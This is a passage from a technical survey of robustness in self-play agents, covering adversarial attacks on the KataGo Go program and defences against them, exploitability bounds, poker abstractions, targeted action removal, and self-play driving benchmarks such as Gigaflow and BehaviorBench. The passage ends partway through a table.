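Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, partly because the exploiter was still predicting KataGo's replies. But ordinary players of its strength would almost never win, so both programs probably share KataGo's weakness.

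Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, a customised KataGo, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best professionals, was given a two-stone head start in a 2026 match against KataGo and won 2–1. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have used the attack against several more programs. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one.

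### How much search helps

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the improvement is slow. In tests of 50 games each, the cyclic exploiter won 82% when KataGo used one million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

These win rates don't show whether search corrects KataGo's judgement or just makes the exploiter's predictions of its moves less accurate. To find out, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but it chose a winning move in eight of them with 500,000 visits, so search does improve its judgement.

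Exploiters can partly make up for this by setting traps that take more moves to play out. In wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the decisive mistake. The average was 8.4 moves in wins at ten million visits by an exploiter that had trained against more search. The researchers also took five positions from wins against KataGo at one million visits and reran the search with one billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

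### Three definitions of robustness

Exploitability doesn't reflect how hard an attack is to find, so Tseng and colleagues use three other definitions of robustness, which suit programs that nobody expects to play perfectly.

A program is *human-robust* if it does not make losing mistakes that people would avoid. In the hypothetical test for this, an observer who knows where the program will go wrong has a reasonably skilled human choose those moves instead, without the benefit of hindsight. The program fails if the human would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. A program can pass and still lose to a stronger player, as long as the human could not have done better.

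*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an opponent that beats the program at a chosen rate while using no more compute per move. For a 50% win rate, it can't exceed the compute used to train the program itself, since a copy would win half the games. The compute used to train any successful attacker is an upper bound, because an attack that takes less may exist. Estimates of exploitability are lower bounds, so both estimates can make an agent look more robust than it is.

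*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a program's results against an exploiter improve as it searches more, compared with how quickly they improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program needs much more extra search to beat the exploiter than to beat the copy, it has a weakness that search doesn't readily correct.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The table gives each exploiter's compute, including that of any earlier exploiter it started from, as a share of the victim's.

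| Program under attack | Exploiter | Program's visits | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-made positions | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
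| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last exploiter in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh cyclic ("atari") | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh cyclic ("atari") | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

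By December 2023, KataGo had trained on more than three times as many games since the change, but Tseng and colleagues still found two successful attacks: another cyclic attack and the gift attack, which exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the exploiter's stones comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

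Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data, and by May 2024 the gift exploiter's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero and the cyclic exploiter's from 65% to 3%. But the researchers then trained another exploiter, which builds a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest exploiter and training that exploiter to beat the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the exploiter and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. It quickly learned to beat each exploiter more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. By the end, it had lost a little ordinary playing strength but was still clearly superhuman.

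The last exploiter in the series, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Another exploiter, trained from an early starting point without using any of the intermediate versions of KataGo, leaves many of its own stones in "atari", meaning that KataGo could capture them on the next move. Rather than capturing them, KataGo connects two parts of its ring and loses the whole group.

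The fresh exploiter won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other exploiter won 59% against the same program with the same amount of search, so the 4% mostly reflects a weaker attacker rather than robustness. But the defence did have some effect, since the fresh exploiter stopped improving, while the original exploiter had gone on to beat the undefended KataGo at high visits.

The exploiter's slightly larger search, 600 visits to the program's 512, doesn't explain the result. When the researchers cut the exploiters' search to 64 visits, the fresh exploiter, the gift exploiter and a third one still won between 55% and 91% of games against opponents using 512 visits.

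KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. A ring of stones may be too large for this process to handle well. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so the researchers expected it to cope better, according to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work.

Researchers trained a transformer Go program from scratch and estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic exploiter, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits, so convolution is not the sole cause of the weakness.

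The exploiter that attacked the transformer had used 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer, mostly because that total includes the original attack. The extra training alone took about 73% as much compute as training the transformer. The result is therefore good evidence that transformers have the weakness, but poor evidence of how much compute an attacker would need to find it from scratch. KataGo has since added its own transformer networks, which its release notes describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of compute. The attacks described here predate those networks.

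None of the defended programs was human-robust, since even an amateur could defend against the cyclic attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with the larger ring.

The defences did better on the other two definitions. Successful attacks generally took more compute against them, though often still much less than training the victim. Extra search also worked well against the gift exploiter and the fresh exploiter, but not against the strongest exploiter for each defence. The defences would therefore give some protection to an operator who can run a lot of search and limit outsiders' access, but not to one who needs KataGo never to make a beginner's mistake.

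### Why the weakness survived

Three explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. The first, already mentioned, is that self-play explores too little. Large rings are rare in normal games, so a program that plays only against copies of itself seldom has to evaluate one. Many programs trained by self-play have the same weakness, which fits this explanation.

Too little exploration can't fully explain the weakness, because it persisted after KataGo had trained against many rings. The exploiters in the nine-round experiment varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside it. A human can defend against all these versions in the same way, but KataGo learned to handle each one and then lost to the next. This suggests that its network generalises poorly, perhaps because it learns to recognise particular shapes but not to count a ring's liberties.

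Some evidence also suggests that a deeper search problem contributes. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board* suggested that the gift and atari attacks delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network and search to detect. KataGo's developer replied that the atari and transformer attacks still target cyclic groups. The two views are compatible, since the longer-trained exploiters win both by making KataGo misjudge a ring and by delaying the capture.

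The third explanation is that KataGo has trained against too few attacks. Finding an attack takes far more computation than learning to defend against a fixed one. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days (days of computation on one graphics processor) to train the defender and about 18 times as many, 5,114, to train the exploiters. The computation needed to find attacks is therefore the main obstacle to training on a much larger collection of them.

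The nine rounds also provided less variety than nine independent attacks would have, because each exploiter started from the previous one and all nine used cyclic attacks. A defence trained on nine unrelated strategies might generalise better, so this experiment is only weak evidence against training on many attacks.

Evidence from KataGo's main training run is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that reaching a 90% win rate against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits might take 10,000 GPU-days of further training, and thought enough defensive training might make attacks require impractical amounts of compute. But Tseng and colleagues later reached a 75% win rate against the May 2024 version, which had received nearly five times as much defensive training. They added only 293 GPU-days to an exploiter that had already had about 1,155 days of further training. The compute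 needed for an attack was therefore probably not rising as fast as the earlier estimate implied.

Making the programs stronger does not seem to help either. As the transformer and a small convolutional program improved during training, the original exploiter won more games against them. This doesn't prove that their true exploitability rose, because the exploiter had trained against a strong KataGo and may be best suited to strong programs. Wang and colleagues noticed that an early, weak version of KataGo often escaped one form of the attack because it made unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead. A program makes fewer of these moves as it improves, so it can lose this accidental protection.

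The original cyclic exploiter won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. Wu considers 8 by 8 Go tentatively solved, with KataGo finding most of the best opening lines. A program that plays almost perfectly has few mistakes to exploit, but Tseng and colleagues don't expect AI systems to reach that level in complex real-world tasks.

The remedies they suggest, PSRO and the method behind DeepNash, would directly address the lack of exploration. If poor generalisation is the main problem, the population would also need many versions of each attack, and a program trained this way might still lose to a new version. The most informative test would be to train a strong Go program by one of these methods and then attack it with both new and retrained exploiters.

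## What happens when the rules or the dynamics change

The attacks on KataGo all kept to the rules of Go. A low exploitability figure doesn't directly cover a game with a new rule or different odds. It gives an indirect guarantee, which is useful when the change barely affects the payoffs but not when a small change has large consequences.

### A bound for nearby games

Two zero-sum games for two players can have the same strategies but different average payoffs, $u$ and $u'$. If these payoffs differ by at most $d$ for any pair of strategies, an agent $x$ with exploitability $e$ in the first game has an exploitability of at most $e + 2d$ in the second.

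To prove this, note first that the agent's payoff against each opponent falls by at most $d$, so its worst-case payoff also falls by at most $d$:

$$\min_y u'(x,y) \ge \min_y u(x,y) - d = v^* - e - d.$$

Similarly, the worst-case payoff of every strategy rises by at most $d$, so the new value of the game, $w^*$, is at most $v^* + d$. Exploitability in the new game is the gap between the two:

$$w^* - \min_y u'(x,y) \le (v^* + d) - (v^* - e - d) = e + 2d.$$

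The agent's guaranteed payoff therefore drops by at most $d$. The other $d$ is needed because the new game may offer better strategies that the agent isn't using.

Suppose a new rule in rock-paper-scissors pays 1.1 for a win with rock instead of 1. No average payoff changes by more than 0.1, so the exploitability of the even mix rises from 0 to at most 0.2. Its actual exploitability is now about 0.03, the amount an opponent wins on average by always playing rock. For the earlier mix of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the bound is 0.5, but the actual exploitability stays at 0.3 because paper is still the best response.

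The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose the first player picks left or right and scores 0 either way, so every strategy is an equilibrium strategy. If a new rule makes left score $-d$ and right $+d$, an agent that always picks left has an exploitability of exactly $2d$. With $d = 0.01$, the only equilibrium strategy is now to always pick right, but always picking left scores only 0.02 less. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that nearby games can have very different equilibria. But if the payoffs are close, the old equilibrium strategy still has low exploitability, however far it is from the new one.

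Games with similar rules may not have similar payoffs, though. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a fault has a 1% chance of altering the result of each move. A five-move game has no faults 95% of the time, so expected payoffs change by at most about 0.1 and exploitability rises by at most 0.2. A 100-move game has no faults only 37% of the time. Expected payoffs could then change by as much as 1.27, and the bound on the rise in exploitability is 2.54, which is more than the difference of 2 between a win and a loss.

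The bound is also too loose to be useful for the Kuhn poker player who may no longer bet. We can keep the strategies the same by treating that player's attempts to bet or call as passes. Suppose the player always tries to bet, and the opponent folds to every bet and bets after every pass. The player wins 1 chip a hand before the change and loses 1 chip a hand after it. So $d$ is at least 2 and the bound is at least 4 chips, although nobody can lose more than 2 in a hand.

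### Poker programs solved in simplified games

Poker researchers faced a version of this problem when they built programs for a simplified game and then used them to play the real one. Two-player limit hold'em has about $10^{18}$ game states, and by 2009 the best methods could solve games with about $10^{12}$. Researchers therefore solved an "abstraction", a smaller game that groups similar hands or allows fewer bet sizes. They generally assumed that a finer abstraction would produce a less exploitable program.

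Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this on Leduc poker, which is small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. They solved several abstractions of the game and measured how exploitable each solution was in the full game. The table gives the results in thousandths of a small bet per hand. In the three card abstractions, players also learned only whether the shared card matched their own.

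| What both players could do in the simplified game | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|
| Cards: not tell jack, queen and king apart | 755.8 |
| Cards: tell a king from the other two | 272.2 |
| Cards: tell all three apart | 359.9 |
| Bets: all-in only | 238.0 |
| Bets: the size of the pot, or all-in | 373.3 |
| Bets: half the pot, the pot, twice the pot, or all-in | 94.0 |

Refining the simplified game sometimes reduced exploitability a lot, but letting players tell jacks from queens increased it by about a third, and adding a pot-sized bet increased it by more than half. Each of these programs had an exploitability of essentially zero in the game it was solved for. An unlucky choice among several equilibria doesn't explain the increase in the card results, because even the least exploitable equilibrium that Waugh and colleagues found for the game with all three ranks had an exploitability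 of 357.7.

They explain the effect with a small game in which the agent chooses a row, the opponent chooses a column, and the number in that cell is the agent's payoff.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The value of the full game is 5⅓, which the agent can guarantee by playing A one time in nine. Suppose the simplified game contains only row B and column c. The agent plays B, which guarantees 5 in the full game, so its exploitability is ⅓. If we refine the simplified game by adding row A, the agent switches to A because it earns 8 against c. This makes the agent better at exploiting an opponent limited to c, but an opponent in the full game can play d and hold the agent to 0, so exploitability rises to 5⅓.

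Waugh and colleagues prove that if a simplified game restricts only the agent and leaves the opponent every option in the full game, giving the agent more options never makes its solution more exploitable. In Leduc poker, an agent that couldn't tell its own card until the shared card appeared had an exploitability of 219.3 when solved against an unrestricted opponent. Agents with full information that were solved against opponents with restricted views of their cards were more exploitable, scoring between 345.7 and 491.0. However, a game with even one unrestricted player is usually too large to solve.

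Finer abstractions seemed to produce stronger programs. Waugh and colleagues note that, roughly speaking, the team that solved the largest abstract game won the annual computer poker competition each year. These results are evidence of playing strength against other programs, not against best responses.

In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), Johanson, Waugh and colleagues introduced a faster way to calculate best responses, which made it possible to measure exploitability exactly in limit hold'em. They found that solving a simplified game more exactly could make a program more exploitable in the real one, much as a statistical model can overfit its training data. Strong programs had substantial weaknesses. Polaris beat human professionals in 2008, but its exploitability was roughly a quarter of a bet per game, according to lecture slides from Swarthmore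 College. Limit hold'em no longer needs these simplifications, because Bowling and colleagues solved the full two-player game in 2015.

### Taking actions away

In the poker experiments, the real opponent had options that were missing from the simplified game. An agent can also lose options, for example when a robot's motor fails or a software service shuts down. Losing an action removes some of the agent's strategies and can change the value of the game. An opponent's ordinary move, by contrast, changes the agent's situation but leaves it every reply the rules allow, and a best response already accounts for all such moves.

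In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an adversary to choose which of a self-play agent's actions to remove. In each situation, the adversary could remove one action, but not the only one available. Each of the 20 to 25 training rounds consisted of 500 games of self-play under the current removals and one update to the adversary. The experiments covered seven environments and five learning algorithms. Five of the environments were poker games, including four versions of Leduc poker with decks of 6 to 40 cards. The table shows the results for the four Leduc versions with DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to predict each action's payoff.

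| Cards in deck | Situations the agent can tell apart | Chips per hand, all actions | Random removal | Targeted removal | Ratio of targeted to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

The adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 to 4.8 times, but nearly all the growth came between the two smallest games. This was mostly because random removal did about half as much damage in the 10-card game, while the damage from targeted removal changed little. Targeting therefore mattered in all four games, but the results are weak evidence that it will matter more in much larger ones. Kujur also calls the increase a trend and not a scaling law.

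The choice of situations explains much of the damage. In six-card Leduc poker, a Q-learning agent (which stores a separate estimate for each action in each situation) lost 2.32 chips a hand to targeted removal, but only 1.03 when the same number of situations was picked at random. It still lost 1.71 when the adversary couldn't see its private card.

Removing actions also did more damage than replacing the agent's action after it chose. In Kuhn poker, the agent lost 1.01 chips a hand to removal and 0.24 to substitution. The gap reflects what this particular adversary could do or managed to learn. It doesn't show that substitution is inherently weaker, because turning every bet into a pass would have the same effect as removing the bet.

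Targeted removal also worked outside poker, though less consistently. In a chase on a five-by-five grid, the fleeing player's average score fell from 0.70 to 0.04 with random removal and to −0.58 with targeted removal. Removing "up" everywhere made no difference, because the player found another route. In a resource-collection game, the targeted adversary did only slightly more damage than random removal, and removing "up" everywhere helped the agent. Losing an option can't increase a player's value in a zero-sum game, so this improvement suggests the agents were already playing poorly before the removal.

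Much of the harm came after the change, as opponents learned to take advantage of it. When a trained six-card Leduc agent first played under the removals, it lost 0.58 chips a hand. After further self-play under the same removals, it lost 2.65, and an agent trained from scratch under them lost 2.71. The same pattern appeared in Kujur's other study, on Kuhn poker. When the first player could only check and fold, it lost 0.93 chips a hand to an opponent that kept learning, but 0.14 to a frozen one. When the only change was that it could not make the opening bet, and it could still call or fold later, it lost 0.07.

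Population training with PSRO didn't solve the problem. The same first player lost 0.28 chips a hand with a population of three policies, 0.42 with five and 0.60 with fifteen. The loss grew with the population, although Kujur describes larger populations as an improvement. Since this player can only check and fold, the differences reflect how well the opponents learned to exploit it. Training against random removals also gave little protection in Leduc poker. One version reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82 chips a hand, but with another the loss was 2.64.

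None of these experiments tests whether less exploitable agents cope better. The exact exploitability Kujur calculated in Leduc poker was 1.63 per player before the removal and 1.93 afterwards. A random player scores about 2.37 on the same scale, based on figures from Timbers and colleagues, so this agent was highly exploitable from the start. Kujur also doesn't report the values of the altered games, so we can't tell how much of each loss was unavoidable and how much came from poor adaptation. A useful follow-up would remove the same actions from agents of known exploitability and compare each with the best possible play in the altered game.

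### Searching for positions where a strong team errs

An agent can also fail when the rules stay the same but play starts from an unusual position. Samvelyan et al. developed a method called MADRID to find such positions and used it on the football agent TiZero, which had trained with self-play and a hand-made sequence of practice tasks. They varied only where the ball and the 20 outfield players started, and limited play to 128 steps instead of the 3,000 in a full match.

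MADRID measures regret by comparing TiZero with other policies playing from the same position. Scoring a goal counts 1, conceding one counts −1 and neither counts 0. If $r$ is the comparison policy, $T$ is TiZero and $\theta$ is the starting position, the estimate is

$$V_\theta(r,T) - V_\theta(T,T).$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the first team's average score. If the comparison policy scores a goal against TiZero from a position where TiZero doesn't score against itself, the estimate is 1. The best possible policy would do at least as well as the comparison policy, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret, apart from sampling error.

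The comparison policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and the simulator's three built-in bots. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, and keeps the highest-regret position found so far for each combination of cell and comparison policy. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored position and its comparison policy.
2. Move the ball and players by small random amounts.
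3. Play from the new position four times and average the estimated regret.
4. Store the position if its regret is higher than that of the one already in its cell.

Keeping a separate record for each cell prevents the search from returning many copies of the same mistake.

TiZero did slightly better than the comparison policies from random positions, but from about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and the weaker policies scored against it about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and three defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them.

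These results show that TiZero had learned some parts of football badly, even though it did well in matches. They don't show how often the mistakes would make it lose a match, because some of the positions might never arise in normal play. The regret estimates are also noisy, since each is based on only four repetitions, and keeping the highest estimates probably exaggerates the regret somewhat. But several of the mistakes are plain enough on video that noise alone can't explain them.

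### Putting the dynamics inside the worst case

MADRID finds weaknesses after training, whereas distributionally robust Markov games are meant to prevent weaknesses to changed dynamics in advance. In an ordinary Markov game, the current state and the players' actions determine the probability of each next state. The robust version replaces each set of probabilities with a range of nearby sets. A common choice of range includes every set that can be reached by moving at most a fraction $\rho$ of the total probability from some next states to others. Each player then tries to maximise its average payoff under the worst dynamics in the range.

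The designer's choice of range determines which action a cautious player takes. Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 1 with a probability of 90% and to a state worth 0 otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a state worth 0.8. Under the original dynamics, the risky action is better, at 0.9. With $\rho = 0.2$, its worst case falls to 0.7. If the range includes only outcomes that were already possible, the safe action still earns 0.8, so a cautious player switches to it. If the range also includes new outcomes, the safe action could lead to the state worth 0 with a probability of 20%, so its worst case is 0.64 and the risky action is better again.

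For a single agent that wants a guaranteed payoff, we can treat the opponent and the dynamics as one adversary. The game is still zero-sum, and the minimax guarantee covers every opponent under every change within the range. Finding an equilibrium between players is harder, because the worst-case dynamics differ for each player and their worst-case payoffs no longer add up to zero. Wang cites a proof that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is "PPAD-hard" even in two-player zero-sum games where only the payoffs are uncertain. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient algorithm exists for such problems.

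Many researchers therefore aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends actions and no player gains by ignoring the recommendations from the start. The table compares how many simulated steps are guaranteed to be enough to find one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the length of the game, $A_i$ the number of actions of player $i$, $A_*$ the largest of these, and $\varepsilon$ the allowed error. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$.

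| Type of game | Source of the guarantee | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Earlier work cited by Wang | $SH^4\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Robust | Shi and colleagues, 2024 | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Robust | Wang | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ |

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) gives the second guarantee. The amount of data it requires grows with the product of the players' numbers of actions, because its method estimates the dynamics separately for every combination of actions. Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations. If the game lasts ten steps, $\rho$ is 0.2 and the allowed error is 0.1, this guarantee requires 1,000 times as much data as the ordinary one.

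Wang's method avoids the multiplication but depends more heavily on the other quantities. Halving the allowed error requires 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the other two methods. In this example, Wang's guarantee requires less data than the second one only when there are eight or more players. All three figures are upper limits, so better methods may need much less data.

Robust training can also make agents too cautious when nothing changes. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, tested this in a small coordination game in which four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. As more agents choose the risky action, the possible reward rises, but so does the chance that the group falls into a trap. The researchers trained one set of agents on the original dynamics and another to allow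 for a shift of 0.3, then froze both sets and increased the chance of the trap.

| Shift in the dynamics | Average reward, ordinary training | Average reward, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.392 | 0.338 |
| 0.4 | 0.063 | 0.277 |

Agents given robust training earned about 14% less reward than those given ordinary training when nothing changed, but more than four times as much under the large shift. Ordinary training was better only for shifts below about 0.1. In a separate test, agents trained to allow for a shift of 0.1 earned 0.214 under the large shift, and allowing for more than 0.2 added little benefit. Allowing for a modest shift may therefore provide most of the protection.

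This is encouraging, but it comes from one toy game with three random seeds. The version of the algorithm with the theoretical guarantee evaluates every combination of the agents' deterministic policies, so the experimenters had to simplify it and have the agents learn independently. The test changed only the chance of the trap, which is the risk that the robust agents had trained for. They coped with a somewhat larger shift than they had allowed for, but the test provides no evidence about other kinds of change, such as the loss of an action.

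## Driving and cooperation with unfamiliar others

Preparing for worst-case dynamics made Ghosh and colleagues' agents slightly too cautious when the dynamics didn't change. Preparing for the worst possible driver would make an agent far more overcautious, because almost any move on a road is dangerous if another driver is trying to crash. Researchers studying driving and cooperation therefore seldom search for the worst opponent. They usually test agents with drivers or partners that the agents haven't trained with.

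### Why worst-case play doesn't suit the road

Suppose a car comes to a junction where another car is supposed to give way. Crossing safely scores 1, a crash scores −10 for each car, and waiting scores 0. Waiting has the best worst case, because the other car might not stop, but an agent that always waits never reaches its destination. If other drivers give way with probability $p$, crossing scores $p - 10(1-p)$ on average. This is better than waiting when $p$ exceeds about 91%, and at 99% the average is 0.89.

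Worst-case play ignores $p$, which makes sense in a zero-sum game. At the junction, though, a driver who refuses to give way also loses 10 points, so worst-case play guards against someone who acts against their own interest. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes have come in variants of zero-sum games, while driving is probably "general-sum", meaning players can gain or lose together.

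By contrast, testing an agent with drivers held out of training shows how it does among plausible drivers, but doesn't guarantee a minimum score with drivers outside the test.

### Gigaflow

The strongest evidence that self-play can prepare an agent to deal with unfamiliar others comes from Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a single neural network that controls every car, truck, bicycle and pedestrian in the simulation. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. They estimate that training costs less than $5 per million km, which puts the full run under $8,000.

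Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users on one of eight artificial maps, which the simulator randomly stretches, skews and flips. Road users receive rewards for reaching their goals and keeping to their lanes, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The simulator weights these rewards and penalties randomly for each road user, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Road users also vary in size and handling.

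The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of other road users, so it has to respond to drivers whose priorities it can't observe. This is still self-play, since one network controls every road user, but the drivers it encounters are more like those in population training.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the network without any human driving data, then tested it without further training on three benchmarks from other groups. CARLA has routes of 1 to 3 km with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds taken from recordings of real traffic. The network beat the best earlier specialist on all three. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, and the researchers attribute all of them to faults in the benchmark or to other road users. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged five of these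 to be avoidable and the network's fault.

The network coped with new roads and with drivers it hadn't trained with, but those drivers weren't people. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars ran on versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula that sets a car's speed mainly from the gap to the car in front. nuPlan's standard test also requires little negotiation. PDM, a rule-based planner that checks for collisions but can't change lanes, scores 92.1 out of 100 on it, close to Gigaflow's 93.8.

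Gigaflow's cars also averaged over 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States. In that test, copies of the same network drove all the cars, with reward weights set to put safety first. The figure shows that the copies drive safely around one another, but it is little evidence of how well one copy would drive among unfamiliar drivers.

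### Eight kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark that tests planners in more varied traffic. It uses the 1,000 most interactive scenes from a large set of recordings by the self-driving company Waymo, including merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. A planner drives one car through each scene with each of eight kinds of traffic. It scores 0 if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping.

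The table compares three planners. The first learned by self-play with a simple, fixed reward for reaching its goal without colliding or leaving the road. The second is PDM, and the third is SMART, which learned by imitating human drivers.

| Other traffic | Self-play planner | PDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play drivers of the same kind | 59.5 | 29.2 | 33.8 |
| SMART | 47.2 | 30.4 | 36.8 |
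| Aggressive drivers | 46.5 | 20.8 | 23.7 |
| IDM | 45.1 | 24.1 | 28.1 |
| Normal drivers | 42.6 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| Mixture of aggressive, normal and cautious | 42.6 | 12.7 | 14.9 |
| Cautious drivers | 40.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Replayed human drivers | 37.1 | 20.7 | 38.3 |

The self-play planner scored 59 among other self-play drivers, 45 among rule-based drivers and 37 among replayed human drivers, who follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the planner had overfitted to the drivers it trained with.

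The self-play planner scored 32% higher among self-play drivers than among IDM drivers, but this may be because self-play traffic is easier to drive in. PDM, which never trained with self-play drivers, also scored 21% higher among them, and a planner that runs on IDM scored 36% higher.

The collision figures are better evidence. Throughout training, the self-play planner caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, and roughly ten times as many among IDM drivers. Its collision rate among IDM drivers did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of experience. A more detailed reward, which also covered comfort and lane-keeping, produced an even larger gap between the two rates. The planner was therefore not learning to handle other drivers from more self-play of the same kind.

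Even so, the self-play planner beat PDM and SMART in every kind of traffic except replayed humans, where SMART's lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. Distelzweig and colleagues also combined PDM with the self-play planner, which took over when every option PDM considered would fail. The combination beat the self-play planner alone in seven of the eight kinds of traffic, and scored 52 among replayed humans.

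### How far the two results conflict

The two studies tested different planners on nuPlan's standard test, where Gigaflow scored 93.8 and the BehaviorBench self-play planner scored 67.2. Some of this difference reflects comfort, which the BehaviorBench planner's reward did not include. That planner also kept a safe time gap to other cars much less often than PDM did.

Distelzweig and colleagues don't dispute Gigaflow's results. They describe its randomised rewards as an effective way to make self-play generalise, but say the method takes a huge amount of training and someone still has to choose the range of rewards. They trained their own network with randomised rewards and used it to generate the aggressive, normal and cautious traffic in their main comparison. They did not include it there as a planner, so the comparison doesn't show whether randomised rewards would have prevented the overfitting.

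*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) works towards reproducing Gigaflow with open software, but did not reach its performance. A newer system did well by adding still more variety to training. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) note that Gigaflow trained on a few artificial maps without construction zones, crashed vehicles or jaywalkers. They trained on real maps from several cities, added these hazards and rule-based road users, and randomised rewards and handling. One network, trained without human demonstrations, took the top score on both nuPlan's standard test and InterPlan, a set of unusual hand-made scenes.

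These results suggest that self-play generalises when training is varied enough. They don't show which kind of variety matters, because Gigaflow and TerraZero both vary drivers, vehicles and roads all at once.

### More maps and a little human data

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, varied only the number of training maps between runs. Each map consisted of the road layout, starting positions and destinations from one nine-second Waymo recording. The self-play cars scored 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with no randomised rewards. Each run lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving.

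They also trained versions with 30 minutes of human driving data. They first fitted an imitation policy to this data, then penalised the self-play policy for departing from the imitation policy, much as AlphaStar's developers did with human games. The table shows how often each policy caused a collision in 200 highly interactive scenes it had not trained on.

| Training maps | IDM traffic, no human data | IDM traffic, 30 minutes | Replayed humans, no human data | Replayed humans, 30 minutes |
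|---|---|---|---|---|
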